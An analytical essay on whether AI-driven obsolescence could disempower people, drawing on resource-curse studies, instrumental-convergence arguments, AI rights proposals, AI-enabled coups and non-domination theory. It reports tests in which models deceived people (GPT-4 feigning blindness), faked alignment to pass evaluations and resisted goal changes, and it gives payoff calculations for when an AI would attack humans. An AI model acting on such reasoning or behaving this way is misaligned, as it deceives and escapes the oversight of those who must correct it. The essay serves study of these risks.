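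The findings for existing democracies are more reassuring. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) studied 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and found that depending more on resource income made autocracies less likely to become democratic, but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Other studies have had mixed results on this, and Ross notes that oil may weaken democracies that are poor or have weak institutions.

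Norway is the standard example of a country that escaped the oil curse. It was already a working democracy when companies found oil there, so citizens could monitor how politicians used the money. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* lists Canada and Denmark as other oil producers that are stable democracies, and adds that Latin America's oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbors.

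Autocracies can also treat their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and had also kept the same ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers spend money on their people when they fear a revolt. If they are right, Omanis benefited because they could threaten the government, even though it did not need their taxes.

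### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Oil states still need people to staff the army, the police and the ministries, while an AI state might not. In Norway, oil provides only about 30% of government revenue, so the government still depends heavily on taxpayers. These studies may understate what full automation would do, because no country in them could have replaced its whole workforce. An automated police force would also make rulers less afraid of revolt, and that fear seems to have helped people in Oman.

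Other differences make AI look less dangerous. Oil profits often go straight to the government, while AI profits go first to private companies. If several companies sold similar AI systems, competition could lower prices and give customers much of the benefit. Ross's finding about the 1970s suggests that the curse depends on who collects the money. A government that taxed many competing companies might depend more on society than one that owned a single oil company, though it might have to answer to the companies' owners more than to its voters.

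The oil studies therefore give some reason to think that citizens of established democracies can keep the vote after their work is no longer needed. They offer much less hope to people under dictatorships who want democracy later.

### Pensioners, votes and laws

Pensioners show that people can have political power without working. Since 2011, British governments have generally raised the state pension each year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest. Employers have little use for most of the people who receive it, but politicians protect it because pensioners vote in large numbers. Politicians need votes to win elections whether or not the voters have jobs, so automation does not remove their dependence on voters.

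But pensioners live among people whose work the state needs. Those workers have parents on pensions and expect to receive pensions themselves. If a government tried to take away pensioners' votes, workers could strike, and officials and soldiers could refuse to help. If nobody's work were needed, voters would have no such allies. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue, but argue that a government would risk less by ignoring or weakening them.

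Lowering the risk of holding on to power illegally does not give a leader a reason to do it. Most politicians in stable democracies leave office when the law requires, and probably not only because they fear a general strike. Many of them believe in elections, and each expects rivals, judges and party colleagues to object to a breach. The pensioner example shows that these norms can protect people who contribute little to the economy, but not how long the norms would last if a leader could break them without facing a strike or a mutiny.

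Laws might protect people's property as well as their votes, but even perfectly secure property might not preserve their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge about the English landed aristocracy, which started the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This could happen without the landowners losing their land, because others were getting richer faster. Human owners of houses and ordinary savings could fall behind AI companies in the same way, although a former aristocrat with a large estate was not helpless.

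### Whether there is time to respond

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the whole process will be much slower, with AI spreading through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they also rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. Hospitals, courts and banks will likewise have to change how they work, and will be especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of directing and checking AI.

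If they are right, voters and legislators will see the early effects long before machines have replaced most people, and could correct mistakes while governments still need people's taxes and employers still need their work.

The evidence since 2025 on how quickly AI is taking over human work is mixed. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, much faster than a change that takes decades. But AI is easiest to adopt at an AI company, and the labor market as a whole had changed little by late 2025. Many people can also start using a product without giving it any authority. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users within three years of its release, but many of them may have used it only for small tasks such as writing an email.

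Slow change helps only if people notice what they are losing. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), human control could decline so subtly that nobody notices until people have already given up their authority. An army might first let AI rank targets, then recommend strikes, then carry out strikes unless an officer objects within a minute. An officer would still formally be in charge at every stage. The paper recommends tracking such systems over time to detect losses of control early.

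Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would be so passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protests, political movements and plain dislike of being told what to do. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

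Jedlička goes further and predicts that the expectation of superhuman AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before any such AI exists. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. If enough people believed that AI was about to make them powerless, they might organize against it while they still could.

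This is a good objection to the idea that disempowerment is inevitable, but a weaker one to the idea that it is likely, because resistance can fail. A conflict over AI might lead to strict laws, but it might also lead a frightened government to automate its police sooner. Jedlička expects the future to branch in several directions and does not predict that the resisters would win. His argument suggests that timing matters a great deal, because a strike against automation has more force before the work is automated than after.

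### AI that represents people

People might also use AI to defend themselves. Very few citizens can read a 500-page bill, and fewer can negotiate with the people who wrote it. An AI system loyal to its user could do both every day. It could warn her when a change in the law would hurt her, and help her organize with thousands of others who felt the same way. Citizens might then have more influence over their governments than they have ever had. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose developing such AI delegates.

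A loyal AI delegate could not replace lost bargaining power, though. A union's negotiator gets results partly because the members can stop work. An AI delegate might understand a bill perfectly but have nothing to offer or threaten if the government could safely ignore the people it represented. Companies and governments would probably also have more powerful AI systems. Loyalty to individual users would not solve the insurers' problem, since both insurers' AI systems did what their owners wanted. Delegates might help by negotiating a rule for everyone to follow, but somebody would still have to enforce it.

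People could also lose control to the AI they delegate decisions to. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines AI that always acts in people's best interests and makes better decisions than they would. They therefore let it make more and more of their choices, until they lose the skills to choose for themselves. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone a court considers unable to make them.

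*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) contains a mathematical model of how an adviser's influence could reduce a person's control. It measures her loss at time *t* as

Disₜ = V(alone) − E[Vₜ]

V(alone) is how well she could have met her original goals without the adviser. E[Vₜ] is how well she can expect to meet the same goals, given how her relationship with the adviser has developed. If she could have achieved 100 alone and can now expect only 90, her loss is 10.

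In the model, a person's goals can stay the same while she loses control. As the adviser's influence grows, the outcome she could secure by ignoring its advice gets worse. For example, someone who had let an AI manage her business for years might no longer know the suppliers well enough to run it herself. A benevolent adviser reduces the measured loss, so she might still do well, but she would be relying on its benevolence. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and the model does not estimate how common such losses are.

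### How far people already defer to AI

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyze 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, lead them to adopt value judgments that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. They distinguished this from taking advice or losing a skill, as when a sailor who uses GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars but is no less able to go where he wants.

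The most common severe risk, distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher when people talked about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users asked for complete romantic messages, apparently sent them word for word, and returned immediately for the next one. Others called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. A few later regretted sending messages the AI had written, and "it wasn't me" was a common complaint.

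Even at a rate of one in a thousand, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 100,000 severe cases a day. Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes from conversations on which users chose to send feedback, so it may partly reflect a change in who sent it.

Users gave these conversations higher ratings than average. AI companies use people's preferences to train their models, so a company that trained its model to please users might also train it to encourage deference. Sharma and colleagues found that even a system trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering one. Competition for users could increase deference even if no company intended it. The researchers also say that some people may simply like to defer.

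The study mostly measured the potential for harm, and it covered only single conversations with one company's product. Most of its findings concern private life, and someone who lets AI write their love letters can still vote as they like. The link to political power is indirect. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone while expressing their human members' values less faithfully. They also cite signs that British members of Parliament use AI to help write their speeches. A politician who uses AI to polish a speech gives up little control, but she would give up much more if she asked it what to think about the bill.

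### A cause or a lost safeguard

People can lose bargaining power without losing control. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic way of getting it back. If citizens let AI run their country's economy but could still vote to change the AI's instructions and have the change carried out, they would not have lost control.

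Obsolescence by itself therefore removes a safeguard. Rulers and companies can neglect people with fewer consequences, and people are less able to hold them to account through strikes, boycotts and protests. People lose control only if the remaining safeguards also fail, and either someone takes advantage of people's weaker position or competition pushes everyone into doing so. The oil studies suggest that established democracies have a fair chance of keeping those safeguards, and that people in autocracies have a worse chance of gaining them.

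Much would depend on which jobs machines took over. If they did all the farming, accounting and programming, but people still staffed the army, the police and the courts, a government that canceled elections would need thousands of people to go along with it. If machines did those jobs too, the government might need only the few people who gave the machines orders.

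## Would machines overthrow people they no longer need?

Machines that staffed the army, the police and the courts might one day stop taking orders. If they used their position to seize power, that would be a takeover, not gradual disempowerment. Many AI researchers take this possibility seriously. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the average researcher saw about a 19% chance that humans would lose control of advanced AI, resulting in extinction or something similarly bad.

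The argument that machines will overthrow people needs at least four premises:

1. Some AI system, or group of systems, will be able to defeat humanity.
2. Its goals will conflict with what people want.
3. Power over people helps with most goals, so the AI will seek it.
4. Nothing will stop the AI.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a longer version in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates it as six premises about the period up to 2070. The premises are that it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that people have strong incentives to do so. Agents with the right goals turn out to be much harder to build than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use. Some agents with the wrong goals seek power over people, humanity loses all power, and this is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional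 on the earlier ones, so their probabilities multiply. If each probability were 80%, the chance of catastrophe would be about 26%.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, is far more confident. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. MIRI thinks that such an AI would very likely pursue goals, and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. But it also thinks governments could prevent extinction by responding aggressively enough, so even MIRI does not treat the fourth premise as inevitable.

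### Where obsolescence fits in

Obsolescence matters mainly for the first premise. An AI that outperformed people at nearly every job would probably also outperform them at the jobs that matter in a conflict, such as planning, engineering and breaking into computers. MIRI expects AI to pass the human level quickly, partly because transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

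Go has fixed rules, and a program can practice it millions of times without consequences, but it can't practice overthrowing humanity that way. An AI could also be better than any individual worker and still lose to billions of people who controlled its electricity supply. As Cotra points out, AI might be able to take over while it still needed people for physical tasks, so the first premise could be true before people were obsolete.

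Obsolescence might also make the fourth premise more likely, because people who no longer ran the data centers would find it harder to shut them down. But it isn't evidence for or against the second. Digital computers made the human computers obsolete without having any goals. An AI that made every accountant obsolete might have goals that people approved of, or terrible ones.

Bostrom (2012) defends a similar separation between ability and motive in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligent AI could in principle want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. If the thesis is right, people can't infer from an AI's intelligence alone that it would be kind or hostile. The thesis describes which minds are possible,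 and which ones developers actually produce depends on how they build them.

### Why an AI might have the wrong goals

Developers cannot write down everything that people value, so they often reward an AI for something simpler. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Developers might not notice such mistakes in a more capable system, especially if the system had a reason to hide its goals.

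Thorstad accepts that some mistakes like these will happen and go unnoticed, but doubts that they will become catastrophic. An AI that cared slightly too much about whether people drank green tea would have the wrong goals, but it would be very unlikely to overthrow a government because of them. A takeover requires an AI that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or that values something else enough to outweigh that harm.

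He also thinks that modern language models are less likely to make crude mistakes, because they learn from writing on nearly every subject. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research. The model answered that it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

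This shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan. It is weaker evidence about what a powerful AI would do, since an AI could understand why a plan is wrong and still carry it out, and a model that had only learned which answers people like would have given the same answer.

### Why power might be useful for almost anything

The third premise comes from the thesis of instrumental convergence. Bostrom argues that some things would help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Survival is the simplest example. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". An AI with the goal of counting sand would have a reason to avoid shutdown even if it did not value its own existence.

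A machine whose goal is to count sand would also have a reason to stop programmers from giving it a new goal, because it would then stop counting. Bostrom allows exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goals so that it always keeps its promises, because others would then make deals with it. Southan, Ward and Semler go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* and argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

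Training might also encourage an AI to seek power. An AI can often get good results by acquiring money, tools and influence, so a developer who rewards good results may also reward the AI for seeking power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that punishing the AI whenever it visibly seeks power could instead teach it to do so discreetly, or where nobody is watching closely.

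Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make the thesis precise in 2021. They define the power an agent has in a situation *s* as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onward, and R(s) is the reward it gets for being in s. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards. E is an average over the different rewards the agent might value. An agent therefore has more power when it is better able to achieve its goals, whatever they are.

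Turner and colleagues prove that situations with more options give an agent more power under most ways of assigning rewards, and that keeping options open is usually the best choice. Suppose an AI can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favorite, it will prefer to stay on three times out of four. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents that care enough about the distant future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

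### Gallow's and Thorstad's objections

Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagines a superintelligent AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or invent new technology would delay the milk.

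Gallow then supposes that an AI's desires are random and works out which choices those desires would favor. He finds that the AI would lean toward choices that left less to chance, preserved its desires, and gave it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources or self-improvement. Having more choices can overlap with having more power, but an agent might get more choices without taking anything from anyone. Gallow concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

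Thorstad adds that agents usually care about more than one thing. He would find money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. A takeover follows only if an AI wants power so much that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

He also argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues is far from proving that an AI would attempt a takeover, since it could avoid shutdown without attacking anyone. He raises another objection through a thought experiment called Dreamland, a network of harmless states that the AI could enter instead of shutting down. Once there, it would only count sheep and could never leave. If Dreamland contained 20 such states and the outside world offered three outcomes, the same counting would lead us to expect the AI to choose Dreamland 20 times out of 23. This reasoning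 would imply that developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland.

This seems absurd, because an intelligent agent would see that all the sheep-counting states were much the same. In any case, counting outcomes is a poor way to predict what the agent would do. Somebody walking past an old woman could harm her in a hundred ways and help her in one, but harm is not a hundred times more likely, because what the person does depends on what they learned to care about.

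In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad. He models an agent that moves through a series of choices and chance events, and concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power helps with most goals. But he also proves that it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, whether an AI would gain more power from controlling a shipping company or a laboratory might depend on whether it wanted to move goods or make discoveries.

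Tarsney argues that the thesis becomes more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome could achieve almost any goal, so its particular goal would matter much less. The milk-delivery AI has no such opportunity, but a superintelligence might. He adds that developers would find it hard to be very confident, before releasing an AI, that they had removed a default tendency to seek power. He is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument because he doesn't know how hard it will be to give AI the right goals.

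Gallow and Thorstad are right that instrumental convergence does not make a takeover the default outcome, but that does not show a takeover is unlikely. An AI with strong scruples might never attempt one, even if it would find the power useful. Without those scruples, it would have to weigh what it could gain by attacking people against what it would lose, both in the attack and from people being gone.

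### When an AI loses its reason to keep people

If people are useful to an AI, it loses something by getting rid of them. Obsolescence removes this reason to keep them. Suppose an AI controls 70 of the world's 100 units of resources and people control the other 30. The AI's goal is to get as many units as it can. If it leaves people alone, it keeps its 70 and gains another 20 from their work, perhaps because they repair its power stations and chip factories.

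If the AI attacks, the fighting destroys 10 units. The AI has a 90% chance of winning the remaining 90 and gets nothing if it loses, so an attack is worth 0.9 × 90, or 81 units on average.

| | Peace | Conflict | Better for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work is worth 20 | 70 + 20 = 90 | 81 | Peace |
| Human work is worth nothing | 70 | 81 | Conflict |
| Human work is worth nothing, but the AI values human welfare at 15 | 70 + 15 = 85 | 81 | Peace |

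The AI has the same goal and the same strength in the first two rows. It attacks in the second only because people are no longer useful. In the third row, people are just as useless, but the AI leaves them alone because it cares what happens to them.

This care would not have to be the AI's main motive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can want power without wanting to wipe out its rivals, since it may care at least modestly about the welfare of people in other countries. In the example, any value above 11 would be enough for peace, but the AI would need to care more if an attack were safer or less destructive.

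Even if human work were worthless, an AI would do better not to attack if the risk were too high. With a 75% chance of success, conflict would be worth 67.5 units, less than the 70 the AI would keep by not attacking.

An AI might also attack people it still needed if it feared they would shut it down. If it thought there was a 20% chance of this happening in peacetime, peace would be worth only 72 units (0.8 × 90), while conflict would be worth 81.

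The example assumes that human work ends when the AI attacks, but conquerors have often made the people they defeated keep working. If the AI could do this, victory would give it 90 units of resources and 20 from forced labor. An attack would then be worth 0.9 × 110, or 99 units, which is more than peace would be worth. Being useful therefore protects people from extermination better than from conquest. An AI that cared about people's welfare but not their freedom might also seize power and then look after them.

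### Would legal rights for AI keep the peace?

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think the law could make peace more attractive. They propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Companies, which are also not human, already have these rights.

At present, a company owns its AI and can delete or retrain it whenever it likes, with the courts and police on its side. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI with different goals from its owner's would expect this and have a reason to strike first. Threatening to punish the AI would not help much, because it would already expect the worst. They represent the situation with invented payoffs:

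| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | Each gets 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | Each gets 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000, although both could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Any payoffs ranked in the same order would give the same result.

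Granting an AI a simple right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem. People would have to give something up to honor that right, so the AI might expect them to break their promise later. People might also want to act before the AI became too powerful.

Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. If each exchange were worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 exchanges each would have more than the 5,000 it could have won with a surprise attack. Either side would still have reason to attack if it expected the other to, so Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would also help by signaling that people intended to trade.

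Their calculation leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. They say including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed, but with enough discounting, no number would suffice. If each exchange were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, so an impatient AI might prefer to attack.

The proposal also depends on people having something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage to argue that they would. They imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible but is short of computer chips. It might pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live and the AI could then use its own chips to look for primes. But if the AI were short of energy, it would not want to waste any on keeping people alive. It would then have an incentive to seize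 the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

They accept that their proposal would not protect people if human labor became worthless to AI. AI systems might still trade for land or minerals that people owned, but only until they had bought what they wanted. In the earlier example, a contract could help the AI collect the 20 units from human work, but it could not make the work valuable again.

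Legal rights would help most when the AI fears that people will shut it down, because removing that 20% risk would raise the value of peace from 72 units to 90, well above the 81 from conflict. They would do less to prevent a conflict that arises because the AI no longer needs people.

Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded in the past. But neither group was in danger of becoming useless to the other, and traders can also come to like each other.

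An AI with property could also spend its money on weapons or on making itself more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would make its rights depend on not doing this, and would not give it a right to copy or improve itself freely. They think rights would reduce the danger overall, because rights would make no difference to an AI already too powerful to need people.

### What AI models have done in tests

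All these arguments depend on the goals AI systems have, and tests of existing models provide some evidence about those goals. Salib and Goldstein describe a safety test in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had to hire a person online to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked why it needed help, the model pretended to be blind.

The lie is evidence that a model can deceive someone to finish a task, but not that the model was seeking power over anyone, since its testers had set the task. Instrumental convergence predicts such deception, because it can help with a huge range of goals, but this lie was much smaller in scale than an overthrow of humanity.

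In another experiment, Anthropic deliberately produced a version of Claude with bad goals, to see whether it would hide them during safety testing. The model decided to "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed every evaluation. Because the researchers gave the model these goals, the experiment shows that a model can hide bad goals but doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

Salib and Goldstein also cite tests in which models resisted attempts to change their goals, as Bostrom's argument predicts. A model might resist to protect a good goal or a bad one, but either way its developers would find it harder to correct their mistakes.

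Good behavior in a test is hard to interpret too. A model that stays within its limits might have learned to follow them in general, or only when someone might be watching. A model that breaks a limit might have misunderstood it, or might prioritize finishing its task over obeying. Only the last of these possibilities is a small example of the conflict that the second premise describes.

The evidence about what models can do is clearer. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. This supports the first premise, but an AI could have the same skill and use it only to repair the flaws.

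This evidence doesn't show that current models want to rule people, but it is also too weak to show that a much more powerful model would leave people alone. To show that, developers would have to know what the model would do if it had a real chance of taking over, and they can't safely give it that chance in a test.

### Takeover by people with AI

A person who commands AI might use it to take over, even if the AI has no bad goals of its own. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group might seize power using machines that follow its orders, instead of soldiers and officials who could refuse.

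Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and warning the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody warns the authorities is about 1 in 23,000. If machines do most of the work and the plotters need only ten people, the chance is about 90%. Real plots that need 1,000 people have better odds than 1 in 23,000, because many soldiers follow orders without knowing what they are part of, and soldiers are more likely to join if their friends do. But needing fewer people still makes a plot easier to keep secret and harder to stop.

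A coup also needs physical force. Software could help plotters spy on their opponents or shut down communications, but it could not guard a parliament building. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) warn that robots could reduce employers' dependence on workers and increase customers' dependence on the robots' owners. They say this concentration of power might eventually make a coup easier. They also note that armies do not yet widely use fully autonomous robots in combat. As long as human soldiers do the fighting, some of them can refuse to take part in a coup.

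Obsolescence matters more when people use AI to seize power than when AI itself takes over. Many people in history have wanted power, so the motive is not in doubt, but they were often stopped because they could not find enough people to help. Machines that made soldiers and officials obsolete would remove that obstacle, even if most accountants and nurses still had jobs.

Giving AI the goals its commander wants would not prevent a coup that the commander was planning. A perfectly obedient AI would be worse than a human army, because it would never refuse an order. One remedy is to build AI that refuses illegal orders, but such an AI would have to disobey the person in charge, and people also fear that disobedience in a takeover by machines. It would have to refuse to help anyone seize power and still let people shut it down.

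## Is it wrong to live under a machine that treats people well?

A machine that took control of society might treat people kindly. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, raised this possibility when *Life* magazine asked him about computers that might one day run a country's economy or its nuclear defenses. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," he said (Darrach, 1970, *Shaky, the first electronic person*).

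Minsky meant this as a warning. He thought that people who lost control to computers might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. Switching off a computer that ran the economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply. He may not have meant the part about pets very seriously, though. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, the journalist John Horgan (2026) recalls that a former associate of Minsky's asked him not to use an outrageous remark unless Minsky made it three times.

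Others have liked the idea, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said in 2015 that "we want to be the family pet" (quoted in Luck 2024, *Freedom, AI and God*). A well-kept dog gets food, medical care and affection without having to work for them. Machines that looked after people this well might make them healthier, richer and safer than anyone is today.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people living under a machine that treated them well would still be worse off in one very important way, because they would not be free. He bases this argument on the work of the philosopher Philip Pettit.

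### Freedom as non-domination

Pettit thinks a person can be unfree even if nobody stops her from doing what she wants. Many people disagree, and the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called their idea of freedom negative liberty. Suppose a slave has a kind master who never interferes with him. The slave can do what he wants only because his master allows it, and the master could change his mind tomorrow. Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree because he has a master, however well the master behaves.

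Pettit calls the slave's condition domination. One agent dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

- It is able to interfere.
- It can do so arbitrarily.
- The interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

An agent can therefore dominate someone without ever interfering. In 1997, Pettit wrote that interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the agent to respect what the people affected see as their interests. He later described it as interference that the person affected does not control.

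It is also possible to interfere with someone without dominating them. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who may be grateful to someone for locking up the drink. If she asked a friend to do it and can have the key back whenever she insists, the friend interferes with her but does not dominate her.

Governments interfere with everyone by taxing them and making laws. Pettit thinks citizens can still be free if they can object in public when a government decision goes against their interests or ideas, and if their objections can change something. Hamilton uses Pettit's word "antipower" for this ability to hold the powerful to account.

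Pettit also offers an informal test of freedom, the eyeball test. Free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, even if some are much richer than others. A tenant who laughs at all her landlord's jokes because he could evict her on a whim would fail. The test assumes that people generally know whether others have power over them, and a slave who had grown fond of his master might pass it despite not being free.

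### Sparrow's argument

Luck sets out Sparrow's argument in numbered steps, which go roughly like this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. If they should want nothing to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. Therefore, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

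The third step depends on the claim that even a friendly superintelligence, meaning one that is generally well disposed toward people, would be able to interfere arbitrarily in their choices. Sparrow says he has no firm opinion on whether anyone will build one. But he thinks that if there is a real risk of it, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all, and trying to make AI friendly is a distraction.

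Sparrow argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Even if a friendly AI interfered only when this was in people's interests, its power would be compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it when they disagreed. Pettit similarly argues that a paternalist who overrides your view of your own interests, because he thinks his is better, dominates you even if he is right.

The machine might instead ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions, as a civil service does for an elected government. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he says a government must be "hostage to reason". It has to listen to its citizens, and they have to be able to stop it if it fails to convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, so it would consult them only for as long as it chose to.

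*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains why better institutions might not solve this problem. An independent central bank has a lot of power, but legislators can observe inflation, question the bank's officials and change its mandate. They can do this because they understand the bank's work well enough to judge it. If a machine were far more capable than its overseers, they might not be able to tell whether it was doing well, and it could influence the measures they used to judge it. A legal right to overrule the machine would be of little use if nobody could enforce it.

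An off switch would have the same weakness. Safety researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. Rost points out that a corrigible superintelligence would be accepting limits it could overcome, unless its design somehow kept it from overcoming them. If the off switch worked only because the machine let it, people would be in much the same position as the slave with the kind master.

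Developers might also try to build a machine that would never want to harm people. Sparrow replies that people would still be at its mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests, presumably because it was incapable of wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such a limit would count as an agent. If its desires could never change, any mistakes its developers had made about people's interests would also be permanent.

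Luck rejects the point about agency. He says most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. But there might be a moral objection to limiting a machine's desires. Bales notes in *Against Willing Servitude* that many people think future AIs might come to matter morally. If they did, designing one so that it could never want anything for itself might wrong it.

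Sparrow's reply also depends on what it means to say that a machine "could" harm people if it wanted to. A democracy's army could seize power if enough soldiers wanted to, but hardly anyone would call Norwegians slaves of their army. A coup would need thousands of soldiers to agree, and many would refuse, while a superintelligence would not need anyone's agreement. Even if its developers had somehow made a harmful desire less likely than a Norwegian coup, Norwegians can replace generals who worry them, but people could not replace a superintelligence whose desires had begun to change.

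### Luck's comparison with God

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but he doubts that this would be so bad. He points out that if Sparrow's argument works, a very similar argument shows that people should not want God to exist.

He borrows his idea of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who describes a being that is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne thinks such a being would also be perfectly good, because it would know which action was best and no irrational influence would keep it from choosing it.

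Sparrow's replies seem to apply to this God too. God would understand people's interests better than they do, but they would not control how God acted on those interests. God might listen to their prayers, but they could not overthrow God if they disliked the response. They also could not look God in the eye as equals. Anyone who wants God to exist, whether or not they believe God does, must therefore reject some part of Sparrow's argument. Luck adds that, by the same reasoning, we should hope there are no wise and benevolent aliens powerful enough to interfere with us.

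Some people would accept this conclusion and say that they would not want to live under a God. Others may want God to exist for reasons that outweigh any loss of freedom, such as the hope of seeing the dead again. Sparrow's claim that people should not want to be dominated could mean either that domination is always bad in one respect or that it is never worth accepting. Pettit's theory supports the first reading, but Sparrow needs something closer to the second to conclude that nobody should want a friendly superintelligence. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets, though he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular.

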